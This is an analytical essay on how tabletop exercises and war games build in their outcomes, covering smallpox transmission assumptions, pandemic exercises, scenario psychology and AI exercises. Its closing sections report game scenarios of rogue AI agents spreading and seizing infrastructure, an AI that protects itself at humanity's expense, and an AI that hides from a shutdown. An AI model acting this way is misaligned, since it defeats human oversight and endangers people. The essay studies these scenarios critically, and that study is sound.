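The designers assumed that each person with smallpox would infect ten others. The attack infected 3,000 people, so the projection rose to 30,000, then 300,000, then 3 million. If each person infected three others instead, the same steps would lead to 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000.

J. Michael Lane, who once ran the smallpox eradication program at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), thought ten infections per patient was far too high. He told Scientific American for its article *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, if any, and that most transmission required prolonged exposure. People with smallpox don't become infectious until they have symptoms, and by then they usually feel too ill to get out of bed. Lane also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate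 the sick.

The answer affected policy. The US government planned to offer the vaccine to 10.5 million people in phases. Lane would have started with about 40,000 emergency and medical workers, then vaccinated the contacts of any cases. The vaccine can kill, so a plan based on an exaggerated threat could cause avoidable deaths.

In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, CDC researchers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) built their own model. They used a transmission rate of three, which they considered notably higher than most historical averages. They found that this rate affected the results more than any other number in the model. Without intervention, doubling it increased the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold. In one run that started with 100 infected people and included both vaccination and quarantine, the outbreak ended within a year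 after about 4,200 cases.

The same researchers reviewed past outbreaks in *Appendix I: A Mathematical Review of the Transmission of Smallpox* (2001). In most reports, each case infected fewer than two other people on average, and in many, fewer than one. The commentator Steven Milloy used these averages in Fox News' *Smallpox attack exaggerated* to argue that the exercise had been "critically flawed."

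But an average below one is weaker evidence than it appears. Consider an outbreak that starts with one imported case and ends after *N* cases. Everyone except the first patient caught the disease from someone in the outbreak, so *N* people caused *N* − 1 infections. The average is (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is below one for every outbreak that ends, however contagious the disease. A London outbreak with three cases accordingly has an average of about 0.66, and one in Cardiff with 47 cases has 0.97. To learn how fast smallpox spreads before anyone controls it, researchers have to look at the early generations separately. (A generation is one round of infection, in which the current patients infect the next ones.)

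According to Duffy, the designers began with 34 occasions on which a traveler had carried smallpox into a country that no longer had it. Of these, 24 happened in winter, when the disease spreads most easily, and six closely resembled the conditions in the exercise. Those six produced between 10 and 19 second-generation cases. The designers regarded ten as conservative because Americans travel a lot and few were still immune. The exercise briefing put the susceptible share of the population at 80%.

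The Dark Winter exercise relied especially on Yugoslavia's 1972 smallpox outbreak. A pilgrim brought the disease home from Iraq and infected 11 people, and doctors didn't recognize it until those 11 had infected 140 more. That is about 13 each, higher than the exercise assumed. The 140 then infected only 23 people, or about 0.2 each. In the meantime, according to the Center for Health Security's web page *Dark Winter*, President Tito had imposed a nationwide quarantine and immunized the whole country.

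The Yugoslav outbreak therefore supports a transmission rate of ten only while nobody knows about the outbreak. In Dark Winter, the government knew about the first generation of cases, a generation or two earlier than the Yugoslavs did, but the projection still used a rate of ten for three more rounds. The designers could reply that the United States had enough vaccine for only about 4% of its people, so it couldn't vaccinate as widely as Yugoslavia did. It could still isolate patients, though the briefers warned that 16,000 cases with 100 contacts each would mean tracing 1.6 million people.

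The Yugoslav figures also reflect local conditions. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) argues that the exercise's designers ignored who caught the disease. Most patients came from marginalized Albanian communities in Kosovo with few public health services, which made the outbreak harder to control. A few people also caused much of the spread. One patient, who passed through three hospitals, infected 38 others.

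The best evidence on early spread is *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), which reviews 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first patients infected a median of two people. The median was 15 when the outbreak spread mainly through a hospital and doctors had missed the first case. It was four when doctors missed a case in the community and one when they recognized it.

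So ten is a believable figure for an unrecognized patient in a crowded hospital, but a poor one for the average patient in a country that knows it has smallpox. The historical figures may still be somewhat low for a modern attack, since most people in those countries had received the vaccine as children. *Vaccination and Clinical Severity* assumes a rate of five without any intervention and cites a published estimate of 6.85.

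### Separating the virus from the response

A virus's transmission rate depends on both how contagious it is and how people respond to it. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* separates the two by comparing patients who brought smallpox into Europe with those who caught it there after authorities had begun to respond. Between 1958 and 1973, control measures reduced transmission by about 75%. A cut of that size would lower a rate of three infections per case to 0.75, so the outbreak would shrink, but it would lower a rate of ten only to 2.5, so the outbreak would keep growing.

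Three designers of Dark Winter, O'Toole, Inglesby and Randall Larsen, later helped organize Atlantic Storm, according to the Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* page. In this January 2005 exercise, former prime ministers and other senior figures played national leaders facing smallpox attacks in several countries. It used very different assumptions from Dark Winter, with each case in the first generation infecting three people and each case in the second infecting 0.25. The project's director, Brad Smith, told Relias Media (*Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*) that the team had tried hard to choose numbers that a broad range of health officials would accept.

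The table applies these assumptions, and some mixtures of them, to an attack that infects 1,000 people.

| Transmission rate at first | Response after the first round | New cases, first round | New cases, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None (Dark Winter's constant rate) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | Cuts transmission by 75% | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 | None | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | Cuts transmission by 75% | 3,000 | 2,250 |
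| 3 | Cuts the rate to 0.25 (Atlantic Storm) | 3,000 | 750 |

By the second round, Dark Winter's assumptions produce 133 times as many new cases as Atlantic Storm's. Lowering only the virus's transmission rate, from ten to three, reduces the number from 100,000 to 9,000, a factor of 11. Adding Atlantic Storm's response reduces it to 750, a factor of 12. The two assumptions matter about equally at this stage. The response matters more in later rounds, because it multiplies the gap by 12 in each round, while the virus multiplies it by a little over three.

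Atlantic Storm may have gone too far in the other direction. A fall from three to 0.25 is a 92% reduction, better than the 75% that European authorities achieved against much smaller outbreaks. Yugoslavia achieved a similar reduction, but only after vaccinating about 20 million people. Neither exercise could test how well governments would control smallpox, because the organizers had already assumed an answer when they chose the numbers.

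Dark Winter's warning about a vaccine shortage is better supported than its death toll. Meltzer and colleagues found that authorities gave a median of 2,155 doses per case to stop past outbreaks. At that rate, the stockpile of 12 million doses would cover about 5,600 cases. An attack that infected 3,000 people would exceed that number in the next generation even if each person infected only two others. Large outbreaks might need fewer doses per case, and researchers showed in 2002 that doctors could dilute the existing vaccine and still protect people. But the stockpile was small under almost any assumption about the virus, and the government soon bought enough for the whole population.

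### Pandemics without an attacker

Exercises about natural pandemics are a useful comparison because they have no attacker and can be checked against a real event, COVID-19. If they exaggerate the harm too, the cause can't be a rule that favors the attacker.

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that involved federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, tourists returned from China with a new strain of H7N9 influenza that spread easily between people. The organizers projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital stays and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

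Event 201 took place in New York that October, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation invited 15 leaders from business, government and public health to respond to a fictional coronavirus that had spread from pigs in Brazil. The scenario ended after 18 months with 65 million people dead worldwide. In January 2020, when the resemblance to the real outbreak attracted attention, the Johns Hopkins center said the exercise had not been a prediction.

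Event 201's scenario had 65 million deaths, more than four times the roughly 15 million that the World Health Organization estimated COVID-19 caused in 2020 and 2021, even though that estimate covers a longer period. One reason for the gap is that the scenario ruled out a vaccine in the first year, whereas COVID-19 vaccination began within a year of the first cases. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Adding these gives about 35 million, still well below 65 million, so the exercise's virus must also have been deadlier or harder to slow down.

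Crimson Contagion, by contrast, assumed too few deaths. It assumed 586,000 in the US, a count that COVID-19 passed in the spring of 2021. That was close to the toll for roughly the first year, but only about half the eventual toll of more than 1.1 million. In Britain, a 2016 influenza exercise called Cygnus assumed between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people there.

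These three exercises show no consistent error in one direction, but three is a small sample, and people remember them because they resembled later events. Other organizers had been practicing for Nipah virus, monkeypox and contaminated milk powder. With that many scenarios, one was likely to resemble a real event.

The exercises on natural pandemics also assumed that the virus could already spread easily between people. Crimson Contagion began after H7N9 had gained this ability, just as Dark Winter began after terrorists had acquired smallpox. The real H7N9 virus has infected more than 1,500 people since 2013 but has never spread easily between them, and most animal viruses that infect a person don't go on to spread among people.

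Crimson Contagion was accurate about many of the ways the response to a pandemic would fail. A draft report described confusion about who was in charge, shortages of protective equipment and disagreements over closing schools, all of which happened in 2020. The exercise missed one of the worst early failures, when the CDC sent out faulty test kits and the country lost weeks in which it could have tracked the virus. The scenario was an influenza pandemic, and laboratories already have influenza tests, so officials had little reason to practice responding without a test. The main part of the exercise also lasted only four days, too short for the public to tire of restrictions or for hospital staff to quit.

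In other respects the exercises were too gloomy. In Dark Winter, crowds rioted because they couldn't get the vaccine. In 2021 the harder problem in the United States was that millions of people refused a COVID-19 vaccine. Smallpox kills about 30% of its victims, far more than COVID-19 does, so a smallpox epidemic might still cause riots. But planners who prepared only for a vaccine shortage would have been unready for widespread refusal.

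### Recent exercises

Organizers have kept the late start since COVID-19. In April 2025, the WHO ran Exercise Polaris, in which 15 countries spent two days responding to a fictional virus that was already spreading around the world. They practiced sharing information and moving health workers across borders. That autumn the British government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, in separate stages for the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation. The early stages let officials practice decisions that Crimson Contagion had skipped, but containment still has to fail for the mitigation stage to go ahead.

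*Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, published in 2025, describes a ten-day field exercise for United Nations investigators that Germany hosted in September 2022. Nineteen experts from 16 countries examined an outbreak of drug-resistant plague among refugees in an imaginary country that suspected a biological attack. The outbreak was fixed in advance, as in Dark Winter, but the investigators had to work out whether anyone had caused it.

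## Does playing through a scenario make people think it more likely?

Working through a scenario can make people think it more likely, even if nobody keeps track of who won. CISA's exercise for defense suppliers, for example, includes a data theft. A manager who has spent three hours describing how the company would cope with it may leave with a higher estimate of the risk, even without treating the exercise as evidence that such thefts always succeed. The evidence comes mostly from psychology experiments on imagined events, detailed stories and lists of possibilities. The effect is often small, and sometimes it corrects an estimate that was too low.

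### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates, run shortly before the 1976 US presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did, although they had learned nothing new about either candidate. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can picture it.

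Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and told others only about its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the second. This suggests that a few minutes of imagining can affect what people do later, although buying a subscription isn't a probability judgment.

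Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about a made-up disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Players who struggle to find a workable attack, as some did in the Digital Pearl Harbor game, might similarly come to think an attack is less likely.

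Vividness may also matter less than psychologists once assumed. Thorsten Pachur of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) found that deaths among people's acquaintances affect their sense of risk more than news coverage does, according to a TUM press release (2024). Many psychologists had thought people overestimate dramatic causes of death because the news covers them so heavily. An exercise is more personal than a news report but less personal than an acquaintance's death, so this finding doesn't settle how strongly an exercise affects its players.

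### Detailed stories

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, even though it can't make the story more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The earthquake flood can't be more likely, because it would also count as a flood in North America. But the average estimate (geometric mean) was 3.1% for the earthquake flood and 2.2% for any flood.

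Experts made a larger error of the same kind. The researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a longer story in which the Soviet Union invaded Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union suspended relations.

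A motive can have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction and ranked several possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When that finding included a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Attack scenarios usually include a motive too, along with a target and a plan.

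Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may have taught some of them something by reminding them of a believable way for relations to break down. If so, the mistake may have been the low estimate from the group that hadn't thought of Poland. The experiment shows that at least one of the averages was wrong, but not which one.

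This defense doesn't work for people who answered both versions. In another experiment, 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second number can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the researchers asked a new group how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the mistake. The rate was 11% in a group that estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55 before answering the same two questions.

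Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued many such errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies. Most of the errors in the health survey did disappear this way. People may therefore judge an attack scenario more sensibly if asked how many of 100 groups attempting the attack would succeed.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favor the success of a plan over its failure. A plan succeeds through a single chain of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose an attack takes seven steps and each works 80% of the time. The attack then succeeds 21% of the time. The most common failure, at the first step, happens 20% of the time. Success is therefore the most likely single story, even though the attack fails 79% of the time. An organizer who writes up only the most likely story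 will describe a successful attack.

### Lists of possibilities

Tversky later worked with the psychologist Derek Koehler on a more general explanation. According to *Support Theory* (1994), different descriptions of the same event can lead people to give it different probabilities. People think death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than death from "natural causes," for example, although the two phrases mean the same thing. The theory uses a simple formula:

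judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Here s(A) is the strength of the evidence for A that comes to mind. A list can increase s(A) by reminding people of cases they had forgotten or drawing attention to cases they already knew about.

Doctors make this error too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they came to 164%. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about.

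The effect depends on which examples are listed. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical cases of an event didn't change people's estimates of its probability, but listing unusual cases lowered them. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease," perhaps because the examples distracted them from more common illnesses. A strange attack scenario could similarly lower players' estimates of how likely attacks are in general, if they think about it instead of ordinary attacks.

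*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, found in four experiments with 1,115 participants that people judge an event more likely when it is described with varied examples than with similar ones. For example, participants thought an Italian businessman was more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city." If this carries over to exercises, playing through three different kinds of attack would raise players' estimates more than playing through three versions of the same one.

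### Experts who worked through scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he also had specialists work through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterward, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. This affected "foxes," who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs," who explain events with one big theory. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters, but they could see how almost any scenario might come true.

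Scenarios can also correct overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, argued that they use one bias to counteract another. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, and a convincing story about a different future can make them less sure. For example, a company might be 90% sure that a cyberattack would stop its work for no more than three days, when such shutdowns often last longer. A scenario about a three-week shutdown could improve that forecast because it is so easy to picture.

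The effect on confidence is disputed. In Schoemaker's experiments, business students became less sure after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins. But Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology students became more confident in forecasts of matters such as Chicago's murder rate. Only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, which is a reason to trust their result more. Schoemaker's students, though, knew more about the subjects they were forecasting, which makes them more like most participants in professional exercises.

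Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested experts on decisions that real agencies faced. Executives, government planners and others judged possible investments in American roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. They answered the same questions before a workshop, after their group had studied one scenario, and after they had seen all of them.

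Studying one scenario shifted the experts' judgments in favor of investments that were useful in it. Among the judgments that changed at a workshop for an ocean port, 63% of those about investments that were useful in the group's scenario became more favorable, compared with 47% overall. Of those about investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% became less favorable. The experts acted as if the scenario had become more likely, although the researchers didn't ask them for its probability.

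After seeing several scenarios, the experts were as confident on average at the end of the workshop as they had been before it (81%), although 69% of the individual judgments had changed. After studying one scenario, they changed 71% of all their judgments but only 37% of those they had been certain about. The workshops had no control group, so some of these changes might have happened without the scenarios.

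These were planning workshops. The effect could be larger in a war game or crisis exercise, where players argue, make decisions under pressure and deal with the consequences for hours or days. But players also know the organizers invented the situation, which may make them discount it. In a good test, researchers would ask players for the probability of the attack before the exercise, just after it and several months later. They would also give a comparison group the same facts in a briefing without the story.

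### One-sided sets of scenarios

*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) tested what happens when people work through the possibilities on only one side of a question. Thirty-two experienced search-and-rescue planners looked at a map and estimated the probability that a lost hunter was still inside the search area. Half then considered five parts of the area where the hunter might be, while the other half considered five routes by which the hunter might have left. Everyone then estimated the probability again.

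Among planners who had considered the routes out, the average estimated probability that the hunter had left the area rose from 19% to 22%. Among those who had considered places inside the area, it fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, and experience didn't seem to prevent the effect. But only 11 of the 32 planners showed it, so the result needs a larger test.

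Even a small shift could matter in a real search. Planners normally divide up the search area, but they don't list the ways a person could have left it. According to Hill's earlier research, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the area and planners are slow to extend the search. Security planners may make a similar mistake if they work through ten ways an attacker could get in but none in which the attacker gives up, makes an error or gets caught.

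Under support theory's formula, the balance between scenarios of success and failure matters more than whether scenarios are used at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence a player can think of has a strength of 1 for an attack succeeding and 4 for it failing. The player's estimate of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a series of successful attack scenarios doubles the strength of the evidence for success, the estimate rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. If equally detailed scenarios of failed attacks then double the strength of the evidence for failure, the estimate returns to 2/(2 + 8), or 20%.

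A one-sided set of scenarios also produces an error that is harder to notice than the one Tetlock's experts made. Their probabilities added up to more than 100%, so anyone who checked the total could see the mistake. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting project that taught people to develop scenarios while making sure that their probabilities added up to 100%. He calls the project's training, which took less than an hour a year, a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment.

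That check doesn't help when there are only two outcomes, such as an attack succeeding or failing. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the probability that the heart patient would survive the hospital stay, and others for the probability that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. A player whose estimate of an attack's success has risen from 20% to 33% will likewise lower the estimate of its failure from 80% to 67%, so the total will still be 100%. If that player later supplies probabilities for a model of AI risk, no one will be able to detect the effect of the exercise from the numbers.

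A higher estimate may still be more accurate. An official who left the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise more worried about a pandemic was probably right to be, because many governments had neglected the danger. To investigate why players' estimates rose, organizers could have the same players work through a similarly detailed attack that fails, then ask for their estimates again. If the estimates fall back to where they started, the first scenario probably raised them mainly because it was easy to picture. If they stay high, the players may have learned something that the second scenario didn't contradict, such as that one stolen password opens every system in the company.

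## How do AI exercises end, and how much of that is set in advance?

Organizers of AI exercises usually assume that AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a disaster, and some also assume that the disaster happens. In RAND's exercises, the crisis gets worse whatever the players decide. In games run by the AI Futures Project, and in a game called Intelligence Rising, players can prevent a catastrophe, but the organizers decide how quickly AI improves and often roll dice to decide whether the AI is safe. None of these organizers appears to have published win rates.

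### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" series is about artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as senior US officials advising the president. They discuss a crisis, hear how it has developed, and discuss it again. RAND's Rich Girven says RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness."

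*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. When play begins, a cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving cars and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. This happens whatever the players recommend in the first turn, even if they recommend shutting down the vulnerable machines.

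Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues link this view to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario, so the view mostly follows from an assumption the organizers made about the spread. Players who faced agents in only a few data centers might have been much more hopeful.

The players also found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible, a conclusion that depends less on how far the agents spread. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and prepare to act first around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI were responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. Players in all four runs therefore wanted a faster way to trace such attacks and a back channel to China in place before any crisis. They also wanted ways to strike back at the AI, from isolating an infected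 data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations, so these could have been the concerns of analysts rather than officials. But all 11 players in the last run were current or former government officials, and they raised the same main points.

Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to plan for in detail. RAND runs the exercises to learn what officials would want to know in a crisis and which tools and plans they should prepare. The team chose a loss of control over AI as the scenario because the potential harm is so large, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how this would happen. Scripting the loss of control in advance suits this purpose, but it means the exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is.

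RAND plans to run the scenario again with better-equipped players, who might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. This would show how the new tools change the discussion. But if the organizers also write the new second turn, they would be deciding how well the tools work, so the exercise wouldn't measure how much damage the tools prevent.

The organizers of another RAND scenario assumed that AI can produce a pandemic virus, though whether it can is one of the main questions about AI and biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. As in Dark Winter, someone has already completed the hardest steps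 when play begins. Players debated whether AI is "a force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats, but the exercise couldn't settle this because of the organizers' assumption. The players' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. That would also help against a natural outbreak, so it is worth considering even if the scenario greatly exaggerates what AI can do.

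RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. According to *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), the 15 to 20 players in each session acted as a national cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded the model's developer, which gave it some influence over the company, but acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone could download. The government's influence over the first company no longer solved the problem, however well the players had used it.

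The organizers chose to make the crisis harder, but they didn't create the players' confusion. The players spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis and had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. These problems could also arise in a much milder crisis. The players concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and should be able to test AI models independently.

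The players' existing beliefs can also affect their advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario with no attack. US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. RAND could therefore get different advice from the same scenario by inviting different people.

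### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, calls its game a tabletop exercise, but it is a war game because the players' decisions affect how it ends. Different people play the US government, China, a leading AI company and the AIs.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game starts in April 2027 of a fictional timeline. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in its timeline that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. (The timeline comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a published scenario that itself drew on about 25 of these games.)

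Most of the games end with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. This mainly reflects the rules, because AI improves at the pace forecast in the scenario unless the players slow it down. The results are therefore not evidence for or against the view that AI will take decades to reach that level.

Dice may also determine the AI's goals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who played the AI in one game, rolled for its starting values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would protect itself at humanity's expense if it had to choose. In other games, the AI player draws goals from a distribution that includes good ones, misaligned ones (goals that people didn't intend the AI to have) and mixtures of the two.

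The dice odds affect how often AIs win, just as the mix of assumptions affected how often China won the CSIS games about Taiwan. A useful tally would therefore count the games with misaligned AIs separately.

The project has run the game more than 30 times but describes the endings only in words. It says that cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have led to a world war. The AI does what people intend in some games but not in others. There appears to be no published count of how often humans or AIs came out ahead.

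The time scale is compressed too. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a local session of a version that starts in January 2028, describes turns that take about 30 minutes to play and simulate one to three months each. A four-hour session has at most eight turns, which would cover eight months to two years. This can hurt either side. A government that could organize an emergency response in two weeks may have to wait months of simulated time before it can act again, and an AI that thinks much faster than people gets no more turns than they do.

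One participant played two versions of the game that ended in opposite ways. In the first, the US government was more competent and more worried about AI than players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, the other players acted roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily.

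China failed mainly because it had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and neither its government nor its leading AI company cared much about the risk of an AI takeover. China couldn't even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence was due, which left three to nine turns for diplomacy. One of the organizers thought China could have played more aggressively.

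Two games can't show how often AI would win. Even if humans and AIs had equal chances in both versions, this exact pair of results would occur a quarter of the time. The two games also had different players and possibly different AI goals, so which government was worried may not fully explain the difference. The participant's explanation is better evidence than the score because people can compare it with the real world, for example by asking how much computing power each country controls and what China could offer in exchange for a pause.

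### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is another war game about a race to build advanced AI. Its designers reviewed 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains how the game works. Players usually form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. The teams choose their moves without knowing the others' choices, then a facilitator decides what happens. Each turn represents two years, in which a team can take only two policy actions and also decides which AI research to fund.

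Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments usually reacted to problems instead of preventing them. In a typical example, the world's stability score started at 7 out of 10 and fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. But the designers had written the rules so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The falling score therefore partly reflects the rules and partly the players, who usually failed to act early even after the same thing had happened several times in the same game.

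The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than in their median estimates, to surprise players. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to those estimates.

Dice rolls determine most endings. A team that deploys an AI at the highest level in the game rolls to see whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this level on the final turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to produce a bad ending. The facilitator typically rolls for the ending even when every country has kept an agreement to go slowly until the AI is safe.

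Separate rolls make a race look more dangerous. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the game ends well 70% of the time with one system, 49% with two and 34% with three. This assumes the risks are independent. If all the teams use similar methods, their systems might be safe or unsafe together, in which case the chance of a good ending would stay at 70% however many teams deployed one. The real effect is probably somewhere in between. A race could also lower the 70% itself, because rushed teams do less safety work.

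In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the option of delaying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns. The players were free to choose, and no team ever delayed, even though many players came from backgrounds in which people worry about AI safety. If teams faced this choice in 40 games, zero delays would be compatible with a true rate of delay of up to about 7%.

But real companies may delay at a different rate than players do in this game. The game gives teams conditions for winning, and a team that delays near the end of the session may never see what its AI would have done. A real company could wait six months and still have a business. But it would also face pressures that the players didn't, such as investors who want a return and employees who might leave for a competitor. So it isn't clear whether the game makes companies look more or less reckless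 than they are.

Players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had built such a system. These pauses often prevented a catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that they are less realistic. Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party broke them. That can happen even if most players comply. If each of four parties independently has a 20% chance of breaking an agreement, at least one will do so 59% of the time. In some games the facilitator also asked each party in secret whether it wanted to comply, which may have suggested cheating to players who hadn't considered it.

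In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the team that was losing the race launched an attack to stop the leader. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. The AI Futures Project's game starts after such a theft. That assumption is more believable because players of Intelligence Rising often chose to steal, although both games may attract people with similar ideas about how countries would behave.

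Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and wrote the paper, so they could have pushed the stories in a particular direction. They also shared lessons with each other, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly uses words such as "usually" and "often" instead of counts.

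The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but this may reflect their image of China more than the country itself. The designers also focused on large companies and underestimated how much smaller ones, such as OpenAI, would lead AI development.

### A human playing a superintelligence

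Some features of these games make AI look less dangerous than it might be. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence could probably make better plans than his. The AI player has half an hour to plan several months of activity, and may have to represent millions of AI copies with different instructions.

Facilitators also have limited time. A participant in one of the AI Futures Project's games wanted accurate responses to the players' creative strategies, but found that the facilitator could make only quick rulings. A clever plan may fail because nobody has time to work out what it would do. This affects human plans too, but probably hurts a superintelligence more, since making many complicated plans at once is one of its main advantages.

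Facilitators and players can compensate by assuming that the AI would find a way to win. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is a player's account of a game in Washington based on AI 2027. In the game, the AI openly went rogue and governments unplugged the servers all over the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Play ended there, and after a discussion the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmaneuver everyone, perhaps by a method none of them could think of.

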